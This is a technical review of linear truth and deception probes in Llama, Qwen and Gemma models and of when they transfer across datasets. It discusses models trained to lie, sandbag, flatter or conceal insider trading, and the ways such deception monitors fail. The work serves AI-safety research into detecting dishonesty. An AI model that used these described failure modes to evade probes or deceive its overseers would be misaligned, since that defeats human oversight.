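Marks and Tegmark published the first of these studies in 2023. Their 2024 revision covers Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the datasets each follow a single template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", a translation of one Spanish word, or a comparison of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Others contain the same statements negated with "not" or joined in pairs with "and" or "or", and three less uniform datasets come from earlier research. The probes use the activation at the full stop. Swapping activations at the end of the statement had changed whether the model called it true in a preliminary experiment on the two smaller models.

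Negation reverses a plausible spurious attribute. In "The city of Beijing is in China" the two names are closely associated and the statement is true. With "not" inserted, the names are still associated but the statement is false. Let *c* be the effect of truth on the average activation and *v* the effect of close association. The mean difference is then *c* + *v* for the affirmative statements and *c* − *v* for the negated ones, and the dot product of the two is

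(*c* + *v*)·(*c* − *v*) = |*c*|² − |*v*|²

whatever the angle between *c* and *v*. If association has the larger effect, the two mean differences are more than 90° apart and a probe fitted on one set ranks the other in reverse. Equal effects put them at right angles.

Marks and Tegmark saw this progression in the 13B model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model. Their explanation is much the same as the one above: one feature tracks truth in both datasets, and another tracks it with opposite signs. However, their evidence comes from plots of the leading principal components, not from measured angles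 between class averages.

Fitting the probe on both kinds of statement should cancel *v* and leave *c*. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy, mostly on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved average accuracy, although most of the test sets had nothing to do with numbers. In the two larger models, mean-difference probes, logistic probes and an unsupervised method all exceeded 95% accuracy on affirmative Spanish translations when trained on both number datasets.

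The same algebra implies that removing the association makes transfer to affirmative targets worse, because there the association still points the right way and is a useful cue. Balancing the attribute did the same in the earlier worked example when the link persisted. The comments under *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a blog post by the user mishajw, contain some informal evidence of this. A co-author of the Marks and Tegmark paper wrote there that, in the 13B model, adding negated statements to the training data usually made transfer to affirmative datasets a bit worse. For instance, training on city statements alone gave better transfer to Spanish translations than training on city statements with their negations.

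Vocabulary does not explain the successful transfers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on short word sequences, with no access to activations, and tested it on the same pairs of datasets. The classifier trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, where the mean-difference probes had reached accuracies of 0.96 on the 13B model and 0.99 on the 70B model. Some word cues reversed between source and target, and a classifier that relies on them does worse than chance.

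Probability is a more serious confound, since language models are trained mainly to predict likely text. A statement's truth correlates with the log probability the 70B model gives it at 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for the negated ones. This explains the reversal mentioned earlier. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes were accurate on the affirmative translations but fell below chance on datasets where truth and probability are anti-correlated. The better truth probes must have detected something other than probability, because they also worked on the negated translations.

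### Model size and a result nobody has explained

In the 7B model, the mean-difference probe did worse than the logistic and unsupervised probes. In the two larger models, it did about as well as the others, and all the probes transferred better. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, which in the notation above means a larger *c* relative to *v*.

Contrary to this pattern, the mean-difference probe trained on city statements and their negations performed poorly on average in the 70B model, while the one trained on the two number datasets performed well. Marks and Tegmark list this as an open question. The city probe reached 0.99 accuracy on negated Spanish translations, so its weak average must come from other test sets. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the cause because Marks and Tegmark centre the data. Variation within the classes is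 a more likely cause. Cancelling *v* removes part of the gap between the class means, and if the remaining direction picks up a lot of unrelated variation in the target, accuracy falls even though the direction is right. The same direction worked well for changing the model's answers, which is consistent with this explanation, but it is still a guess. Measuring the score variance on each test set would check it.

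*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the negation test to newer models. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations of those statements. It compared a mean-difference probe with a logistic probe, a support-vector probe and a small neural network, and counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

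| Model | Topics, out of six, on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

An AUROC above 0.5 shows only that a probe does better than chance. A more informative result is that the choice of probe made a negligible difference from the Llama 2 13B chat model upward. This is expected under the theory, because association and truth coincide almost perfectly in affirmative statements about cities, leaving too few examples for any fitting method to tell them apart.

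Probes can fail to transfer even when a model has a consistent truth direction, so failed transfer does not establish Bao and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models lack one. Two datasets can have directions *c* + *v* and *c* − *v*, which may be more than 90° apart even though they share the component *c*, and a probe trained on both datasets can find *c*. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama-3.3-70B. Linear probes transferred poorly between some kinds of untruth, but a probe trained on all of them did well on each.

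In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a probe designed for the negation problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes the method as regressing centred activations on both the truth label and whether the statement is affirmative or negated, then keeping only the truth component. When all four combinations of label and polarity are equally common, this gives the same direction as the plain mean difference, because label and polarity are then uncorrelated. Bao and colleagues found that the two probes had similar output distributions, and left the newer one out of their main comparison. With training data containing each statement and its negation, a close match is expected. The regression should matter more when the combinations are unbalanced.

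### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on data less like the training statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, all four probes ranked statements joined by "and" or "or" better than chance, and did better with "and" on three of the topics. The probes also transferred to trivia questions and to exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. False worked examples in the MMLU prompt made almost no difference, so the probes evidently responded to the final answer rather than to the truth of the text before it.

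Probes trained on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on simple statements. The error in a class average grows with the variance within the class, so a source distribution with little irrelevant variation can give a better estimate of the truth direction than a matched but noisy one. This may explain the result, though it would explain it better for the mean-difference probe than for the others. The support-vector probe did best overall on the questions. Bao and colleagues used it to filter sampled trivia answers, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. Because they used the support-vector probe, this result does not carry over directly to mean differences.

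### The Fisher direction on unfamiliar datasets

Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction only to test examples from the training dataset, so their results after a shift don't show how well the Fisher direction would have done.

mishajw's post filled that gap for one model, the chat version of Llama 2 13B. It crossed eight fitting methods with 18 datasets and ten layers, giving about 1,400 probes, each trained on 400 questions. The datasets ranged from film reviews and news topics to science exams and the statements of Marks and Tegmark. The score was recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained directly on the target dataset.

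Most methods transferred about equally well, but the Fisher direction was significantly worse than the others. mishajw suspected a bug and checked performance in distribution, on the source datasets, where the Fisher direction beat the plain mean difference. Someone who co-wrote the Marks and Tegmark paper replied that they had found the same thing.

This is the clearest support for the prediction about changed noise. With 400 examples in 5,120 dimensions, the estimated covariance is certainly poor, and a ridge term might have reduced the damage. But estimation error on its own should have hurt the Fisher direction on held-out source data too. Instead, the Fisher direction gained on the source and lost on the target, as in example A, where it had adapted to correlations that did not persist. Broken links between attributes and truth would have favoured the Fisher direction, so on average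 they must have mattered less than changes in the noise. The averages don't show how each pair of datasets behaved. Mishra and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on clinical shorthand, though with a logistic probe instead of the Fisher direction.

The best single probe in the post was also a mean difference. It was trained to recognise the topics of encyclopedia entries, and on average it recovered 92.8% of the best direct probe's accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe was the best of some 1,400 candidates and the other methods were close behind. Recovered accuracy is also not adjusted for guessing. If the best direct probe gets 60% on a two-way question, random guessing recovers 83% of its accuracy.

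### Models trained to give wrong answers

In the tests described so far, the model only read statements, but a monitor matters more when the model's own output is false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight base models, separately on each of 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appears. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob answers according to whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

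The hardest test combines two shifts. The researchers trained each probe on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and applied it to Bob's hardest quarter, with the correct answers as labels. They report the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's contexts, 0.53, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, 0.87. The mean-difference probe recovered 69% of the gap, the logistic probe 68% and the Fisher direction 60%. These correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76, 0.76 and 0.73, so the mean-difference and logistic probes are effectively tied.

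#### Truth and the model's next answer

When the prompt mentions Alice, a true statement is also one that the model is about to call true. The training data contain hardly any exceptions, so again no fitting method can separate the two properties. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the link reverses completely. The probe then follows either the truth or Bob's answer, depending on which has the larger effect on the activations it reads.

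Whether the probes tracked the truth in Bob's contexts depended largely on the layer. Probes in middle layers mostly continued to do so, but those in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers, presumably because the model was by then preparing its output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which the source AUROC had gained at least 95% of its maximum rise above chance. A logistic probe trained on the correct labels in Bob's contexts reached an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as in Alice's, so the transfer failures were not due to missing information about the correct answers.

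#### Two shifts with different winners

A different probe generalised best under each shift when the two were tested separately. When the context changed from Alice to Bob at the same difficulty, the logistic probe recovered 0.81 of the gap, the mean difference 0.76 and the Fisher direction 0.73. The mean difference generalised best from easy to hard questions within Alice's contexts.

The second result fits the theory if harder questions mainly change how activations vary within each class and leave the mean differences pointing the same way. Mallen and colleagues also observe that the mean-difference probe had a fairly poor AUROC on the source data but still transferred well, so its drop was small. The first result fits the theory less well. A broken link should favour the Fisher direction over the mean difference, but that advantage disappears when the attribute is constant within each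 class, as it nearly is here. The theory then predicts a tie, but the Fisher direction did slightly worse. Estimation error could explain this gap, since the probes had at most 4,000 training examples and the activations in most of the models have thousands of dimensions.

#### The split between datasets

The near-tie on the combined test hides large differences. The table gives the share of the gap recovered in transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. It leaves out three datasets where Alice's and Bob's contexts gave similar results, and a city-population dataset whose easy questions all had the same answer.

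| Dataset | How Bob decides | Mean difference | Logistic | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | first digit one too high | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | first digit one too high | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Multiplication | first digit one too high | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Modular addition | first digit one too high | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Squaring | first digit one too high | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
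| City in the northern hemisphere | city lies east of Greenwich | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Sentiment of reviews | review contains a positive word | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Inference between sentences | second sentence contains a negation | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The mean difference did at least as well as the logistic probe on all five arithmetic datasets and worse on the three others. The theory partly explains this. In arithmetic, a result with Bob's error is wrong in both contexts, so the error keeps the same relation to the truth, and mainly the size of the numbers changes from easy to hard. The mean difference should do best when the means stay the same and the noise changes, as it does for addition and subtraction.

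On the hard examples, which were hard for a set of ordinary language models to predict, the Fisher direction scores higher than the mean difference in the inference task (0.78 against 0.65) but lower in the sentiment task (0.70 against 0.74). Misleading clues could explain the inference result. Negation words are a clue to contradiction in that task, so they enter the mean difference. A misleading clue is one reason an example can be hard to predict, and if the link between negation and contradiction weakens among the hard examples, the Fisher direction should lose less than the mean difference. But the sentiment task has the same structure, with positive words as the clue, and the explanation doesn't fit the result there. It remains weakly supported until someone measures the class means and covariances in both datasets.

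The ratios can also mislead when the floor and ceiling are close. For questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so the mean difference's ratio of −1.84 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. For questions about authors, the floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, and the ratios are 5.38 for the mean difference and −3.34 for the Fisher direction. The overall figures avoid this problem because Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before dividing. Even in the table, the floor and ceiling for modular addition are only 0.12 apart, so the difference between ratios of 0.66 and 0.56 is about 0.01 of AUROC.

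The ranking also depends on how the researchers trained the model and worded the prompts. Their main results use LoRA, a method that changes the weights only slightly. Excluding the largest model, the mean difference and the logistic probe both recovered 0.68 with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the mean difference fell to 0.57 and the logistic probe to 0.63. In Mistral 7B, the Fisher direction beat the logistic probe by 0.70 to 0.63 when the prompts used a single template, but varied questions inside a standard frame gave 0.78 for the mean difference, 0.57 for the logistic probe and 0.48 for the Fisher direction.

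### Changing the output compared with classifying it

Several of these studies also tested whether a probe's direction affects what the model does. The size of this effect often doesn't match how well the probe classifies.

Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled Spanish translations and a third to judge, and added the probe direction to the activations at the end of the third. Their measure is 0 if adding the direction has no effect and 1 if the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

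| Training data | 13B, mean difference | 13B, logistic | 70B, mean difference | 70B, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

In the 13B model, the mean-difference direction was far more effective than the logistic direction, although the truth probes classified the same translations about equally well. The advantage was smaller in the 70B model, where the two truth directions were about equally effective at making true statements look false.

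Accuracy and effect can move in opposite directions. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on Spanish translations but reduced its effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. The direction fitted on likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly in general but still had an effect of about 0.7 in both models. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability nearly coincide for the affirmative translations used in the test, but they still consider the result unexplained.

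Mallen and colleagues ran a different intervention, reflecting each activation across the plane perpendicular to the probe direction. The mean difference again changed the model's answers much more than the logistic or Fisher direction did. They suggest that this larger effect may help explain why the mean-difference probe transfers well, citing the view that causally relevant features are more stable under distribution shift, along with Belrose's theorem about worst-case edits. However, the theorem does not address distribution shift. Their results also weaken the causal argument, because the interventions had little effect in the middle layers, where the mean-difference probe was most robust. They note that this may reflect how the model reacts to being disturbed early on.

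#### The November 2026 comparison

Sadeghi and Becker provide the most systematic comparison of steering and classification. They tested both along the whole family of directions from the Fisher end to the mean difference, at ten depths in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best ones for classification. The exception was an early layer of Llama where steering along the mean difference didn't work at all.

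In Gemma, the mean difference classified poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering along it still changed the model's behaviour. It is less clear how well the best classifier steers. For sentiment, it seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference, but when Sadeghi and Becker classified and steered the same texts, a direction near the best classifier steered only 22% to 54% as strongly.

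These results do not show that the Fisher end is better after a distribution shift. The truthfulness test used different questions for training and testing, but all came from TruthfulQA, and the sentiment reviews also shared one source. A covariance correction should help when the training and test distributions match, and in this experiment it helped a great deal. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports a similar order on a random split of its truth data, with logistic and support-vector probes most accurate and the mean difference reasonable. Sadeghi and Becker say they did not test transfer to other truthfulness data.

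*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than false ones, and that a logistic classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 by using this difference in style. A probe that relies on such a cue can score well on held-out TruthfulQA questions but worse on a dataset that lacks it.

Sadeghi and Becker tested transfer between models, which is a different kind of shift. They fitted a linear map between the activations of two models on neutral text, then used it to carry a direction from one model to the other while keeping the concept and dataset the same. The carried covariance-adjusted probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. However, AUROC flattens out near 1, and the same probes kept only 65% to 79% of the distance between the classes. For the plain mean difference, performance after the move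 closely followed performance before it, so Gemma's poor probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in the other two models. As a steering vector, the carried mean difference had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own.

### Limits of clean statements

Across these designs, directions at or near Fisher's outperform the mean difference when source and target match, but the mean difference usually outperforms the unregularised Fisher direction under shift. Neither the mean difference nor logistic regression consistently outperforms the other. None of these studies tested the moderate ridge correction on shifted data, though it did best on matched data and the theory suggests it should degrade less under shift than the full correction.

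Templated statements make the mean difference look more reliable than it is on varied text. When statements differ only in a city and a country, activations within a class have little irrelevant variation, so ignoring the covariance does little harm. Bao and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 1.0 from every probe, including the mean difference, on held-out statements about animals. On the more varied answers and reviews that Sadeghi and Becker used, the mean difference scored between 0.60 and 0.89 even without a shift. A failure from excess variance, as in example B, would hardly show up in templated data.

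These experiments also test the threshold under easy conditions. Marks and Tegmark centred their data, mishajw compared answers to the same question or chose the best threshold afterwards, and most of the other results are AUROCs, which don't require a threshold. When half the statements are true, centring puts the threshold near the midpoint between the true and false averages. But if one message in a thousand is deceptive, the average of all incoming messages is almost the same as the average of the honest ones, so a threshold placed there flags about half of the honest messages.

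Tests on simple statements also don't establish what the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it detects that a statement is true, commonly believed or easy to verify. Mallen and colleagues studied something closer to a dishonest model, but theirs makes errors when a single name appears and has learned to answer truthfully as well as falsely. They point out that a real model might always use a mechanism that agrees with the truth wherever people can check but may not elsewhere. False statements about cities also involve no flattery, concealment or motive to mislead, and probes fitted on one kind of untruth may not recognise the others.

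## Does measured geometry predict transfer between kinds of lying?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests probes on ten kinds of untruth in Llama-3.3-70B. Five of its datasets each contain one type of true and false claim: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional or ethical. The ethical set has 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each. In three more datasets, taken from earlier work on deception, the model lies while playing a role, conceals insider trading, or deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging).

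The last two datasets are new. In the sycophantic set, the model abandons its original answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another one. The matching honest case has the same question and user biography, but the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement cannot distinguish the classes. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then violate the user's expectations, so they count as lies, and false statements count as honest.

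An appendix to the paper compares mean-difference, logistic and Fisher probes. Logistic regression on the average token had the best AUROC when transferring between truth types, so the paper's main results come from logistic probes. The comparison slightly favours logistic probes because it used the five layers where they had already done best.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of untruth it was fitted on. Probes fitted on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four; a definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical claims. But these probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Probes fitted on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the truth types.

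The angle between two kinds of lie also depends on the model's training. Probes fitted on four truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Qwen models showed the same gap only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

### What joint training rules out

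The AUROC of 0.28 is partly due to how the expectation-inverted set is labelled. True statements are the lies in that set, so a probe fitted on it learns to give them high scores. Flipping the probe's sign gives a detector of literal falsehood with an AUROC of 0.72.

Let *a* be the effect of literal falsehood on the average activation, and *e* the effect of contradicting what the user expects. Lies in the ordinary sets are both false and unexpected, so their mean difference is *e* + *a*. Expectation-inverted lies are true but unexpected, so theirs is *e* − *a*. As with negated statements, the two mean differences are more than 90° apart if literal falsehood has the larger effect.

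One probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single kind, so the activations cannot contain only literal truth plus a constant shift caused by the pretence prompt. If they did, *e* would be zero, the two mean differences would be exact opposites, and any direction that ranked one set well would rank the other in reverse. The result also shows that the failed transfers were not caused by missing information or information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

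The joint probe's success does not show that the model has one general representation of lying. If several mean differences are linearly independent, as ten vectors in 8,192 dimensions almost always are, some direction has a positive dot product with all of them, so noise is the only obstacle to a joint probe. The paper suggests that the general direction may be a sum of specialised ones. It also found five mutually orthogonal directions that each classified all the kinds well, so the general direction is not unique. The joint probe was tested on texts from the same ten kinds of lying as its training texts, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform on an eleventh.

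A controlled experiment by Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how completely a narrow training set can mislead. The prompt states a secret bit, and reinforcement learning teaches Gemma-2-9B to report it truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite value. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. A logistic probe fitted on those conversations alone had an AUROC for the true bit of 0.006 with rivals, at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. It also had about twice as many training examples, but no number of ally conversations would make the two labels differ. (Since the prompt contains the bit, the probe may simply be reading a copy of it.)

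The reversal did not occur in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models.

A mean-difference probe is less able than a logistic probe to exploit joint training. Given equal amounts of balanced data from two kinds of lie, its direction is the average of the two mean differences. If these are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the average is (1.5, 0.5). Its dot product with (−1, 1) is −1, so the pooled probe ranks lies and truths of the second kind in the wrong order. The direction (1, 2) would rank both kinds correctly. Rescaling each mean difference to length 1 before averaging fixes the problem for any two kinds whose mean differences don't point in exactly opposite directions. With three or more kinds, rescaling usually helps but isn't guaranteed to work.

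### A cosine weighted by the target data

Two probes whose directions have a low cosine similarity can still give almost the same scores, because cosine similarity weights all dimensions equally and the probes may differ mostly along dimensions where activations hardly vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights the comparison by the target data. For a candidate direction *w* and a reference direction *v* fitted on labelled target data, it is

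MCS = *w*ᵀΣₓ*v* / √(*w*ᵀΣₓ*w* · *v*ᵀΣₓ*v*)

where Σₓ is the total covariance of the target activations, with both classes mixed together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. So the measure is simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the target texts.

It can disagree with the ordinary cosine. Suppose the target classes are equally common, their means differ by (4, 0, 0), and the three coordinates have within-class variances of 1, 0.01 and 100. The reference is the target's Fisher direction, (1, 0, 0). The difference between the class means adds 4 to the variance of the first coordinate, for a total of 5.

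| Candidate direction | Ordinary cosine with the reference | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 0) | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The candidate (1, 5, 0) points in a very different direction from the reference, but its large weight is on a coordinate that hardly varies. The candidate (1, 0, 0.5) is closer to the reference direction but picks up a lot of noise from the third coordinate.

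Across the pairs of datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for.)

### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

In June 2026 Ying and colleagues gave a proof that explains why such a tight relationship should exist. The proof assumes that the target classes are equally common and that the reference is the target's Fisher direction, *v* = Σₜ⁻¹δₜ. The candidate's signal-to-noise ratio on the target is *s*, and the Fisher distance, *z* = √(δₜᵀΣₜ⁻¹δₜ), is the highest ratio any direction can reach.

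With balanced classes, the total covariance is Σₓ = Σₜ + ¼δₜδₜᵀ. Since Σₜ*v* = δₜ and δₜ·*v* = *z*², the three parts of the formula are

*w*ᵀΣₓ*v* = (*w*·δₜ)(1 + *z*²/4)

*w*ᵀΣₓ*w* = (*w*ᵀΣₜ*w*)(1 + *s*²/4)

*v*ᵀΣₓ*v* = *z*²(1 + *z*²/4)

and dividing gives

MCS = (*s*/*z*) √[(1 + *z*²/4) / (1 + *s*²/4)]

This step needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. When *z* is large, the expression approaches *s*/√(4 + *s*²), which does not depend on the dataset.

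The assumption that scores are normally distributed enters only through the transfer formula, which makes the AUROC Φ(*s*/√2). Both quantities are therefore S-shaped functions of *s* that rise steeply near zero, and plotting one against the other removes most of the curvature. The last column of the table below gives values from a straight line with the theoretical slope at the centre, 1/√π (about 0.564).

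| Signal-to-noise ratio | Mahalanobis cosine, large *z* | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The match is close up to a ratio of about 4. Beyond that the AUROC cannot rise any further, while the cosine still can.

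For balanced classes, the limiting expression *s*/√(4 + *s*²) is exactly the correlation between the candidate's scores and the 0/1 labels. If a reference separates the classes perfectly, its scores are nearly constant within each class, so correlating a candidate with that reference amounts to correlating it with the labels.

Ying and colleagues tested the relationship in eight conditions, using ten truthfulness datasets, six gender-classification datasets and eight general language benchmarks. They fitted the reference probe and estimated the covariance on half of each target dataset, then measured the candidate probe's AUROC on the other half. All the probes in this test were logistic.

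| Condition | R² with the Mahalanobis cosine | Smallest Fisher distance | Average Fisher distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truth, layer 33 | 0.980 | 88 | 285 |
| Llama 70B, truth, layer 20 | 0.990 | 22 | 123 |
| Llama 70B, truth, layer 50 | 0.963 | 91 | 534 |
| Llama 70B, truth, layer 65 | 0.976 | 186 | 852 |
| Llama 70B, gender | 0.976 | 26 | 103 |
| Llama 70B, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 42 | 143 |
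| Llama 8B, truth | 0.935 | 44 | 152 |
| Qwen 7B, truth | 0.994 | 154 | 1,451 |

The ordinary cosine's R² was lowest on the general benchmarks, at 0.06. A cosine that accounted for each coordinate's variance but ignored the correlations between coordinates did no better, with an R² of 0.002 on those benchmarks. Standardising each coordinate before taking an ordinary cosine is therefore no substitute for accounting for the correlations.

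### Where the line breaks

Ying and colleagues identify four ways to lose the relationship and test each one.

| Change | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance in place of the total covariance | truthfulness datasets | 0.83 |
| Mean difference in place of the Fisher direction | truthfulness datasets | 0.79 |
| Fisher distances between 0.1 and 2 | simulated | 0.67 |
| Share of positives between 50% and 0.4% | simulated | 0.84 |

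With the within-class covariance, the cosine is exactly *s*/*z*. It no longer flattens, so AUROC plotted against it forms an S-shaped curve. When Fisher distances are small, each dataset has its own slope. At *z* = 1, for example, the slope at the centre is 0.25 instead of 0.56.

Class imbalance is the problem most likely to affect a monitor. If a share π of target texts are positive, π(1 − π) replaces the ¼ in the formulas. With balanced classes and a near-perfect reference, a candidate with an AUROC of 0.92 has a cosine of 0.71. If only 1% of target texts are positive, the same candidate has a cosine of 0.20, though it ranks texts just as well. Using the balanced-class relationship to convert that cosine to an AUROC would wrongly give 0.61. Weighting the labelled target texts so that the two classes count equally would remove the discrepancy.

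#### The mean difference as candidate or reference

The fall to 0.79 may not count against mean-difference probes trained on the source data. Ying and colleagues describe the mean difference in that test as a non-Fisher *reference*, the direction fitted on the target data, and do not say whether they also replaced the source probes. They conclude that their law predicts generalisation for logistic and Fisher probes but not for mean-difference probes. This is narrower than their theorem, which holds for any fixed candidate, including a source mean difference, as long as the reference is the target's Fisher direction.

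A mean difference makes a poor reference because, with *v* = δₜ, the formula's numerator contains the term *w*ᵀΣₜδₜ, which measures the noise that the two scores share. Two probes can then correlate strongly because they pick up the same irrelevant variation. In example B, the class means differed by (1, 1) and the variances were 100 and 0.1. The candidate (1, 0) has an AUROC of only 0.53, but its Mahalanobis cosine with the mean difference is 0.998 because the noisy coordinate dominates both scores. Its cosine with the Fisher direction is 0.06, which correctly indicates that the probe is barely better than chance.

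Anyone checking a mean-difference probe this way should therefore compare the source mean difference with a Fisher or well-regularised logistic direction fitted on the target. Comparing it with the target mean difference can be badly misleading.

### Fisher distances that are too large

The reported Fisher distances run from 22 to 2,725. These values are too large to be believable as properties of the target distributions. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3, and an AUROC of 0.9999 to only 5.3. At a ratio of 22, a probe would almost never misrank a pair of texts.

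Small samples probably account for most of the excess. The half of each dataset used for estimation contains at most about 2,000 texts, but the activations have between 3,584 and 8,192 dimensions, so the estimated within-class covariance has no inverse. Any part of the estimated mean difference that lies outside the observed within-class variation is then treated as almost free of noise. For their Fisher direction, Ying and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to each variance to make the matrix invertible. If they did the same when computing the distances, a part of length ℓ outside the observed variation would alone contribute a distance of 1,000ℓ.

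Noise alone can produce distances of this size. If 600 randomly labeled texts have activations that vary equally in every direction across 8,192 dimensions, the true Fisher distance between the classes is zero. But the estimate is about 700 when the variance in each dimension is 0.01, the average that Sadeghi and Becker measured in their Llama model. This calculation overstates the effect because real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which leaves less noise in the rest. It still shows that a large estimated distance doesn't prove the classes are far apart.

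The inflation probably helps the fit. The closed form is an algebraic identity, so it also holds for the sample averages and covariances. An overfitted reference gives all the positives in its half of the data nearly the same score, and all the negatives nearly the same lower score. The cosine then equals the correlation between the candidate's scores and the labels in that half, which is a fair measurement because the candidate was not fitted to those texts. With a perfectly estimated reference, datasets with true distances of 2 and 5 would have central slopes of 0.40 and 0.52, and a single line would fit them less well.

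So the R² values are sound, but they mostly show that a candidate's performance on one labelled half of a dataset predicts its performance on the other half. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs labelled target data, and anyone with such data can measure the candidate's AUROC directly or fit a new probe. The measure can help explain why a transfer succeeded or failed, but it can't forecast how a probe will do on unlabelled data. Replacing the labels with something else, such as agreement between classifiers, requires further assumptions.

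### A test with mean-difference candidates

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of the licensed use. To build a direction, they had a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the mean of the honest characters' averages from the mean of the deceptive characters' averages. This mean difference weights each character equally. They built one direction from each of ten families of role-play questions and tested each on five datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that the models produced themselves.

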